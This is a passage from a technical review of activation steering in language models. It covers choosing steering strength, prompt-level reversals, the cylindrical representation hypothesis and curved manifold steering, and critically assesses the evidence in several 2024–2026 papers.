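Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way in a simplified model steered with a difference of means, and they observed the same pattern in real models. In their theory, tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. A range of strengths therefore favours the concept before the probabilities collapse onto a few tokens, and where that range lies depends on the prompt.

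They also show that a small strength α raises cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, in proportion to α². Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the increase. Cross-entropy levels off at very high strengths. At a middle layer, a large enough vector dominates the hidden state, and the model then gives the same next-word probabilities for every prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely words under a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

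Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule from this. The operator first finds the highest strength that doesn't make the output degenerate, then searches below that for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

### Working through a sweep

A sweep tries several strengths at several layers and scores the output of each combination. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a small sweep with two candidate layers, 16 and 20. The first round tries strengths from 1 to 5 at each layer on five questions, which takes 50 responses. Among the combinations with an average coherence score of at least 75, the researchers pick the one that expresses the target trait most. The second round varies its strength in steps of 0.1. If they picked a strength of 3, the second round covers 2.5 to 3.5,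 which takes at most another 55 responses. With only five questions, the best combination may have scored well by chance, so it should be scored again on new questions.

Merging the two scores into one number is riskier. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) ranks settings by

trait^0.7 × coherence^0.3

with both scores between 0 and 100. A setting with a trait score of 90 and a coherence of 50 gets 75.4, slightly more than the 74.2 for a setting with 70 and 85, although its text is much less coherent. The formula is reasonable in that study because coherence hardly varied among the usable settings. A minimum coherence score is safer when it does vary.

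*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full results of a sweep. The researchers added a vector called SEAL, which affects how a model reasons, at layer 20 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested it on 500 mathematics questions:

| Strength | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
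| Correct (%) | 42.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Subtracting the vector improves the model's accuracy, and adding it lowers accuracy. The gains at −1 and 1 are five and four questions, which could easily be chance. The best result is at the most negative strength tested, so a more negative one might work better, and the sweep should have continued until accuracy fell. The table gives no coherence scores. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the vector may have helped partly by shortening the reasoning, which would let more answers finish within the limit.

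A measure of the concept alone can give incoherent text a high score. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and traits. Trait expression usually peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell steadily, almost to zero. An automatic measure may not detect that decline.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had to guard against this when they made Llama-3.2-3B write an endless sea story based on Joseph Conrad's novella. They measured how stormy each passage was with a linear probe, but the probe could give incoherent text the highest storm scores. So they had a language model rate coherence separately, discarded the settings that failed, and kept eight combinations of layer and strength that ranged from calm to storm.

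Their best method wrote a passage with each of the eight settings and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the target, compared with 0.80 when the researchers chose one setting in advance for each passage. Because the same probe selected and scored the passages, the project's literary artist also rated a shuffled sample, and these ratings gave a correlation of 0.88. But a language model judged 58 per cent of the passages degenerate, compared with 50 per cent without steering.

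### Why strengths do not transfer

A strength that works in one setup is a poor guide to the right strength in another. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. In two of them, steering with probe weights needed about 20 times the strength that steering with a difference of means did. In the third, probe weights needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two.

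The usable strength also depends on which tokens receive the vector. For Gemma-2B-IT, Gao and colleagues found that most outputs began to break down at a strength of about 50 when they added the vector only to the last prompt token, 5 when they added it to all prompt tokens, and 3 when they added it to generated tokens as well.

Strengths also have to change with the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used the same strengths, up to 20, for sparse-autoencoder features at different layers of a 9-billion-parameter model. Only 2.7 per cent of the features at layer 20 needed a higher strength, compared with 46 per cent at layer 36. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) therefore chooses the layer and the range of strengths together, and accepts a range only if the strengths at both ends produce repetitive loops in at most 5 per cent of outputs.

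Sweeping every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, but the early and late layers can often be left out. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The middle layers worked best for both traits tested, compassion and honesty, with all three steering methods. The differences between layers were large enough to detect with a small set of test prompts.

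### Turning the hidden state and changing its length

Adding a vector turns the hidden state toward the concept and also changes its length, or norm. Let the hidden state have length r, let s be a steering direction of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. After adding αs, we get

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and is orthogonal to s. A strength of 5 increases its length to 11.2 and its cosine with s to 0.45, so the angle falls from 90 to 63 degrees. If the length had been 50, the same strength would have reduced the angle only to 84 degrees. The same strength therefore turns some tokens much further than others. To give every token the same cosine γ, one has to choose α for each token:

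α = r (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the two effects separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first found that nearly all the information the models store about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment is in the angle of the hidden states. Linear probes were almost as accurate on hidden states rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

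Spherical steering, which rotates the hidden state toward the concept without changing its length, was much more damaging than ordinary addition at high cosines, although the reasoning above seems to favour it. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods using the formula above, so that both gave every token the same cosine. Spherical steering caused a larger rise in perplexity, a measure based on cross-entropy, and a larger loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

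They then rotated the hidden state to a cosine of 0.7 and lengthened it by 20 per cent. This reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with rotation alone, but changed target-concept scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that a strongly steered hidden state of fixed length has too little room for other information. Rotation shrinks the part of the hidden state orthogonal to s, whereas addition leaves it unchanged. If the hidden state starts orthogonal to s, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 reduces that part to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71 per cent of its original size. Making the rotated state 20 per cent longer brings that part back to 86 per cent, and making it 40 per cent longer restores that part completely and gives the same result as addition. At this cosine, the 20 per cent increase gave the lowest perplexity in every run, but the experiment tested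 nothing larger, so the best length may be greater.

However, when Aparin and Gaintseva used one fixed strength for all tokens, rescaling the hidden states to their original length after the addition hardly affected the results. The length may matter mainly when a method forces every token to a high cosine. All the experiments steered at a single layer, three quarters of the way up each model, so the best combination of angle and length could differ at other layers.

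### Why the same vector can help one prompt and backfire on another

Even with a well-chosen strength, steering can fail on individual prompts. The log-odds of the desired answer before steering differ between prompts, which explains why the same push is too weak for some of them, but not why steering sometimes makes that answer less likely.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues documented such reversals on multiple-choice questions. Braun reports that they found reliability varied greatly between behaviours, steering failed altogether for some, and vectors often worked less well when the prompt's wording changed. They attributed much of the variation between questions to a bias toward particular answer tokens.

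Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer shows the behaviour, but also adds 2 to the log-odds of "A" over "B". The log-odds of the answer showing the behaviour then rise by 3 when that answer is "A" and fall by 1 when it is "B". If it is "A" in half the test prompts, the average gain is 1, even though steering backfires on the other half.

Braun studied the problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. He made each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 questions. He tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. Steering raised the log-odds of the desired answer on average with all seven, but lowered them for 29 to 43 per cent of the questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

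Better training prompts did not solve the problem. The seven kinds of prompt gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever kind was used. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour. For some behaviours, no single direction may approximate that representation well.

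### Predicting which behaviours are steerable

Two properties of the training data can show this in advance. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual pairs' differences and the steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is short. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

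The second is how well the steering direction separates hidden states with the behaviour from those without it. Braun measures this with the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

in which μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' mean positions along the steering direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Means of 1 and −1 give a d′ of 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 1 if they are 2. Datasets with higher directional agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

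Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the analysis to six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They defined steerability as the slope of the average log-odds against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance of the two groups over all dimensions.

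They also tested manifold capacity, which measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, and intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions in which the pairs' differences vary. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability. The last two columns combine all the models, after removing average differences between datasets or between layers.

| Measure | Individual models | Dataset removed | Layer removed |
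|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The signal-to-noise ratio may predict steerability partly because it reflects the vector's length. A longer average difference raises the ratio and, unless one rescales the vector, the slope too. But directional agreement does not depend on length and predicts steerability nearly as well.

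To find out what these measures detect, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from directions they chose themselves. In this setting, the signal-to-noise ratio tracked how closely the difference of means matched the concept's true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not how crowded the space was, as measured by the largest overlap between any two directions (rank correlation −0.01).

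Separation can also help narrow down which layers to steer, but the result depends on which hidden states one uses. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that the layers with the highest d′ were usually among the best for steering when hidden states were averaged over the whole response. With only the last token, d′ was highest in layers 24 to 30 of a Qwen model for three behaviours, although layers 14 to 18 steered best. Gao and colleagues also cite *What Can We Actually Steer?* as evidence that separation does not reliably predict how well steering works.

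These predictors describe a behaviour or a layer as a whole, so an operator cannot use them to identify which of the 500 test questions steering will shift in the wrong direction.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues argue that some of this variation between prompts is unavoidable because concepts overlap, so introducing one concept into a text usually changes others too, in proportions that differ between prompts.

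For each prompt, the hypothesis describes steering with a cylinder whose central axis runs from the prompt's current hidden state to one that expresses the concept in fluent text. The researchers estimate this axis by running the prompt with and without an instruction to express the concept (a counterfactual pair of contexts).

Suppose the target concept contributes (3, 1) to this change and another concept contributes (1, −1). The vertical parts cancel, so the total is (4, 0) and the axis is horizontal. A general steering vector, averaged over many prompts, will usually point slightly off this axis. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are both about 14 degrees off, but the first leans toward the target concept and the second toward the other one. According to the hypothesis, the first vector will make the target concept appear sooner.

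Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions orthogonal to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarize them with a two-dimensional normal plane. One direction is the off-axis part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the off-axis parts of the remaining concepts vary. The plane contains sensitive sectors, where the target's contribution to the deviation exceeds that of all other concepts combined. Deviations into these sectors help activate the concept, while deviations elsewhere in the plane delay or suppress it.

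The researchers claim that we can predict how strongly a vector acts in the normal plane, but not whether it falls in a sensitive sector. The first claim is weaker than it sounds. Once we know the axis, we can compute the total length of a vector's off-axis part, but the normal plane covers only two of the off-axis dimensions. Two vectors with equally long off-axis parts can therefore have very different components in the plane.

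The second claim follows from having more concepts than dimensions. For example, if three concept directions lie in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, adding one unit of each gives zero. One unit of the first concept then produces the same total change as two units of the first plus one of each of the others. The axis is the same in both cases, but the sensitive sectors can differ because they depend on the mix of concepts. A formula that uses only the axis and the steering vector therefore can't always identify those sectors.

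### How well the tests support the cylinder

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from AxBench, using two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They later repeated the main tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and got similar results.

To look for the cylinder directly, they optimized vectors of 20 different lengths for each prompt to make the model produce a target text. They then ran PCA on these vectors and took the first direction as the axis and the next two as the normal plane. In Gemma, the first direction accounted for 79 per cent of the variance and all three for 95 per cent. But each optimization started from a point on the estimated axis, at a distance that grew with the permitted length, so the vectors would have spread out mainly along one line whether or not the hypothesis was true.

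Next, the researchers moved around the cylinder and measured the loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the target text. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 between directions in the normal plane. With random directions in place of the fitted ones, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The fitted plane therefore affects the output more than a random one, though much less than the axis does. But this could have a simpler explanation. Near any point, a smooth loss falls in one direction and rises in the opposite one, so most planes will have a better side and a worse side. The difference should be larger in a plane fitted to optimized vectors, because the optimization moved them in directions that reduced the loss.

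In the removal test, the researchers split an ordinary difference of means into a part along each prompt's axis and an off-axis part, then shrank the off-axis part in 25 steps. The more of it they removed, the more strength it took both to make the concept appear and to make the text break down. Outputs were most stable with the off-axis part fully removed.

This fits the hypothesis, but removing the off-axis part of a vector also shortens it. A vector 60 degrees from the axis would lose half its length, which alone would delay both effects. Repeating the test with all vectors scaled to the same length would rule out this explanation. The estimated axis is also noisy, because it comes from a single pair of contexts. The difference of means averages 100 pairs, so its off-axis part may contain much of the real concept direction.

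A third test concerned the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis. Gao and colleagues assume that steerability is proportional to

‖v_d‖^(m+n) sin^m θ cos^n θ

where ‖v_d‖ is the length of the axis vector, and m and n are positive exponents. They tried many exponents and reported the best correlation for each value of m + n. These correlations formed a curve with a single peak, which the researchers take as support for the hypothesis.

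The formula is too flexible for this to be strong evidence. It is largest where tan²θ = m/n, so the exponents can be chosen to put the maximum at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The formula also conflicts with the rest of the hypothesis, because it gives a steerability of zero at θ = 0, whereas Gao and colleagues argue that a push exactly along the axis is enough to activate the concept.

Finally, the researchers tested whether prompts with similar axes respond similarly to steering. For pairs of prompts with the same target concept, they compared the cosine between the two axes with the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation in Gemma was −0.034 and not statistically significant, as expected if the axis does not determine the sensitive sectors.

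But the same result could occur even if prompts had no sensitive sectors. Two prompts can have parallel axes and still need different strengths because they start from different log-odds. Noise in the estimated axes, or in the strength at which a judge first detects the concept, would also weaken any real correlation. A stronger test would use some vectors to locate a prompt's sensitive sectors and then predict how the same prompt responds to other vectors.

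Together, the tests only weakly support a cylinder over simpler explanations. They are stronger evidence that the effect of steering varies between prompts, which Braun and others had already shown. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Gao (2026) draws a practical conclusion in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*: "Aggregate trends are reliable; single-sample outcomes are not." This is stronger than the impossibility proof supports, because the proof covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector. An operator can also observe how the model responds once steering begins.

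Fan and colleagues did this with 1.4 million steered responses, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A language model labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it was no longer coherent, and successful otherwise. Averaged over all strengths, steering with a difference of means succeeded only 16 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Formatting concepts such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest, with success rates of 9 to 12 per cent.

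The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the first six tokens of a response. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering and measured how far, and in what direction, the hidden states moved at several layers. Direction was more informative than distance, and the first two tokens accounted for more than 75 per cent of the classifier's total feature importance.

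For the difference of means, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged about 0.8 over the three labels for concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. Part of the task is easy because very high strengths nearly always break the text, and the classifier recognized 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered responses. But it mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successful responses for under-steered ones. Although far from perfect, these results show that the outcome for a single prompt is partly predictable.

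An operator can use such a classifier to choose a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues generated a few tokens at each of 45 strengths, ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success, and generated full responses for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This method found a working strength for about 98 per cent of the prompts that a full search could steer, and it generated about 11 per cent as many tokens as the full search.

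## Deciding between a straight line and a curved path

Adding a fixed vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. This suits a concept whose values lie along a line, but the values of some concepts form other shapes. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a loop, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle of this loop, where hidden states do not occur without steering.

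Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). These steps point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, so no single vector can move every day forward by one. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a point outside the circle, 1.76 from the centre, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday.

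Adding the full vector from Monday to Thursday moves the hidden state from Monday to Thursday in a straight line. Halfway along, the hidden state is only 0.22 from the centre, while Tuesday and Wednesday are both at a distance of 1. To pass through them, we have to follow the activation manifold, the curve or curved surface that the model's natural hidden states lie close to.

### Manifold steering step by step

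Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along such curves. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages, and worked with the last token's hidden state at layer 28. For weekdays, the method has five steps:

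1. Record the hidden states for all 49 questions and use PCA to find the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the 64 components over all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count toward Wednesday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven averages. The curve closes into a loop for days and months but has two ends for letters and ages.
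4. Give each average a coordinate u on the curve. To steer from u₀ to u₁, compute (1 − t)u₀ + tu₁ for values of t from 0 to 1, and find the point on the curve with that coordinate.
5. Substitute this point for the hidden state's 64 components, leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and run the remaining layers.

The last step replaces part of the hidden state, whereas ordinary steering adds to it. Suppose a prompt's hidden state is the Monday average plus a prompt-specific deviation d. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday gives the Thursday average plus d. Manifold steering sets the 64 components to the Thursday average, which removes d from them. That does little harm if the answer is a single word, but in a longer text it could erase other information those components hold.

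It is also possible to add a vector while following a curve. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this in text-to-image models. A small network e estimates the position of the hidden state h along a learned curve s, and the method then adds the displacement

s(e(h) + α) − s(e(h))

The displacement along a curve generally depends on the starting position. If the curve is a straight line, s(z) = c + zw, increasing z by α gives a displacement of αw for every hidden state, which is ordinary steering.

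### Testing the curve against the model's outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's average outputs. For weekdays, an output consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The table summarizes three tests of whether the two curves match.

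| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances: along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances: straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs: along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs: straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, R²: optimized path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
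| Reverse test, R²: straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations compare distances between hidden states with distances along the output curve. The values of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem, because each curve's length from age 20 to age 50 is the sum of 30 steps. If the steps are similar in size, both lengths are roughly proportional to the age difference. The lengths would then match closely even if the ages had random positions, as long as both curves passed through them in the same order. The researchers supplied that order for letters and ages. Refitting both curves with the ages in a single shuffled order would show how much of the correlation comes from the shared order.

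Steering provides better evidence. The researchers moved between pairs of values in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the straight line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

An output p is more natural the closer it is to the output curve. Its distance from the closest point q on the curve is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if the two are identical. The table gives the sum of these distances over the 50 steps. On average, the straight line's total was 2.8 times the curve's. For weekdays, however, the straight line averaged only about 0.019 per step, compared with 0.007 for the curve, so its outputs were close to natural ones for much of the way.

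In the reverse test, the researchers chose 20 points along the output curve and, starting from the straight line, searched for hidden states that would produce them. The resulting paths bent toward the activation manifold, though the path for ages followed it less closely than the others did. For months, letters and ages, the search penalized hidden states whose lengths differed from those of the endpoints, which may have discouraged shortcuts through the middle. But the weekday search had no such penalty and gave a similar result.

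In another experiment, the model read long sequences of nouns generated by a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid, with an unrelated noun at each position. It learned the layout from the prompt, and its hidden states formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position in one direction of the grid, with little side effect on the other direction. Straight-line steering instead made the prediction jump between the endpoints.

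### Metrics and geodesics

An inner product measures lengths in the same way everywhere. A Riemannian metric lets the rule vary from place to place by assigning a matrix G(h) to each hidden state h. A small step Δ then has the length

√(ΔᵀG(h)Δ)

and the length of a path is the sum of its steps. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric.

If the metric G is the same everywhere, geodesics are straight lines. G is constant for both the ordinary inner product and the causal inner product, so neither is a reason to use a curved path. The causal inner product can still change which direction we should add.

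Wurgaft and colleagues describe three ways of steering as geodesics of different metrics:

| Steering method | Metric | What makes a path long |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | I | Distance alone |
| Along the data | I / (a p(h) + b) | Passing through regions with few natural hidden states |
| By output behaviour | JᵀgJ + εI | Changing the output |

In the second metric, p(h) is the density of natural hidden states, and a and b are positive constants. Suppose the density is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 inside it, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Then G is I on the circle and 4I inside, so lengths inside the circle double. The straight line from Monday to Thursday increases from 1.95 to about 3.9, so the route along the circle, at 2.69, is now shorter. Manifold steering does not compute this geodesic but approximates it with the spline.

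In the third metric, J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden state, g measures distances between outputs, and ε is a small constant. Dual steering also follows a curve in the space of context embeddings because it accounts for the output probabilities.

But the shortest path between two outputs may be the jump we want to avoid. Suppose the model gives each day a probability of 1 when that day is the answer. The direct path from Monday to Thursday gradually shifts probability from one to the other and has a Hellinger length of 1.11. The path through Tuesday and Wednesday takes three such shifts, so its total length is 3.33.

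An output metric therefore favours the route through the intermediate days only if we restrict it to natural outputs. The reverse test applied this restriction by choosing its targets on the fitted output curve. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed the restriction in a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the path left the activation manifold.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

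A straight path can also change a second property of the output. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's hidden states formed a curve.

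The researchers took last-layer hidden states for a distribution with a mean of 300 and steered them toward those for a mean of 700, aiming for a mean of 500. Steering in a straight line, by adding the difference of means, produced the intended mean but a much wider distribution than intended. Following a spline through the average hidden states kept the standard deviation close to 100.

This widening is not inevitable. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-odds of a number x over another number y are

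μ(x − y)/σ² + (y² − x²)/2σ²

When σ is fixed, these log-odds change linearly with μ. Adding a vector just before the softmax also changes log-odds linearly, so a suitable vector could in principle raise the mean without widening the distribution. The widening must come from something else, such as the normalization before the softmax or small probabilities that do not follow the normal distribution.

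Steering with probes also widened the distribution when the added vector was the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700. When Sarfati and colleagues instead changed the probe direction gradually, the spread stayed about right, but only for means between 300 and 500. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on means further away, which is more evidence that one direction does not work for the whole range.

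### Is the curve responsible for the improvement?

In the tests by Wurgaft and colleagues, manifold steering and straight-line steering differed both in the path and in how much of the hidden state they replaced. Manifold steering replaced 64 components, while straight-line steering replaced the entire state of 4,096 numbers with a point between two averages. Straight-line steering may have produced less natural outputs partly because it erased more information about the prompt.

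Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, confined both paths to 64 components. They used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model. The table shows how far the outputs departed from natural ones, on a different scale from the earlier table:

| Path | Components replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 64 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
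| Spline | 64 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned path | 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The spline's advantage disappeared, which shows that the original result is not easy to reproduce. But neither of the first two methods steered well. At the end of the path, the target day was the model's top prediction for only 29 per cent of weekday pairs. Because both paths barely changed the answer, the comparison cannot show which is better.

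The learned path is Oozeer and colleagues' own method. They train a small network to encode hidden states so that distances between the codes match Hellinger distances between the outputs, then search for the shortest path under the resulting metric. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or a label for each prompt. With this method, the target was the top prediction for 76 per cent of weekday pairs. The outputs were more natural than the spline's for days and months but less natural for letters and ages.

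We cannot attribute this success to the curve either, because the researchers did not test a straight line that replaced all 4,096 numbers. Similar learned paths confined to 64 components did no better than the straight line. The search also starts from a straight line. For weekdays, a much slower calculation with the exact output metric gave almost the same path. This supports the learned metric, but it could also happen if neither search moved far from its starting point.

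Only 14 per cent of the intermediate ages became the top prediction at some point along the learned path, compared with 95 per cent along the spline, as one would expect if the output metric favours direct jumps. To isolate the effect of the curve, researchers would need to test both the straight line and the spline with 64 components and again with the full hidden state.

### Power-seeking, humour and other open-ended behaviours

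Weekdays have a known order, and the answer is a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy lack these advantages, and they did not test such behaviours.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a curved method on such behaviours in *Curveball Steering*. The method uses kernel PCA, which adds products of the original coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. For a hidden state (x, y), the added coordinates might be x², xy and y². A straight step in this larger space can correspond to a curved one in the original space. The method takes the step, maps the result back approximately, and restores the part of the hidden state that the mapping lost, so it keeps more of the original prompt than replacement does.

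The table compares it with an ordinary difference of means. The first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The other rows give the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, out of 100.

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
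| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better on seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, but on only three of the eight open-ended ones. In Llama, it did much worse on humour and rudeness. The straight method hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, so it may have needed a higher strength. The two methods take steps in different spaces, and equal strengths do not change the model equally. The scores also do not measure whether the steered text stayed coherent.

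In a more controlled test, Raval and colleagues placed two groups of artificial data points on a sphere and varied its curvature. The methods performed similarly when the surface was nearly flat. At high curvature, straight steps left the surface and the curved method had a clear advantage. This confirms that curvature can matter, but not that humour or rudeness is curved enough for it to matter there.

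The most relevant evidence for open-ended text comes from *PersonaManifold* by Xu, Xu and Wu (2026). They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. For each persona, they averaged the hidden states over 40 questions and subtracted the average without a persona. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between two personas through this network. They smoothed the route with a spline and added points from the resulting curve to the hidden state, rather than replacing the state.

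The benefit of the curved path depended on how far it departed from a straight line. For the quarter of pairs where it departed most, the curved path raised the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B's replies from 0.58 to 0.72 and the share of steps that moved personality traits in the intended direction from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.69. For the quarter where it departed least, the surface is nearly flat and the two paths almost coincide, so all methods performed similarly.

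Most of the improvement seems to come from the curve's route, not just from avoiding the weaker steering at the midpoint of a straight line, where the vector is shorter than at the endpoints. Rotating one persona's vector into the other's, much like the rotation that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, also avoids this shrinkage but scored only 0.60 and 0.55. Human raters also found the curved method's dialogues more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5 on average compared with 3.41. These results support curved steering of open-ended text more strongly than Curveball's mixed trait scores do, though they concern blends of two personas, not a single behaviour such as refusal.

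### When the extra work pays

A straight line and a curve that end at the same hidden state give the same output there, because the model processes only the state it receives. Someone who wants the answer "Thursday" can therefore substitute the average hidden state for Thursday directly. A curve is useful for stopping partway, for example at a mean of 500 or a blend of two personas, or for moving many different starting points by the same amount.

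Fitting a curve also requires examples of intermediate values. With only refusals and non-refusals, we have two averages, which determine a straight line but not how a curve between them should bend. We would need examples of partial refusal, or enough variation within each group to estimate the shape of the surface.

If such examples exist, a simple check is to compare their average hidden state with the nearest point on the straight line. If the gap is small relative to the ordinary variation between prompts, the straight line is probably good enough. Another check is to divide the curve's length by the straight line's. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday, 1.15 from Monday to Wednesday and 1.38 from Monday to Thursday.

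Xu and colleagues recommend the curved method when the ratio of the curved route's length to the straight line's exceeds 1.2, as it did for about 60 per cent of random persona pairs. This threshold does not carry over directly to other set-ups, because they measure the curved route relative to how much nearby personas vary, but the straight line in ordinary units. Doubling every hidden state would roughly halve the ratio without changing the shape of the surface. Raval and colleagues' ratio has a similar problem, because it divides a distance between hidden states by a distance between a network's codes for them.

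It is safer to measure both lengths in the same units and treat a ratio of 1.2 as a reason to test the curve, not as proof that it will help. Routes through a network of neighbours zigzag between data points, so they are longer than the straight line even on a flat surface. They therefore need a further control, which is to repeat the calculation on random points with the same covariance to see how large the ratio would be without curvature.

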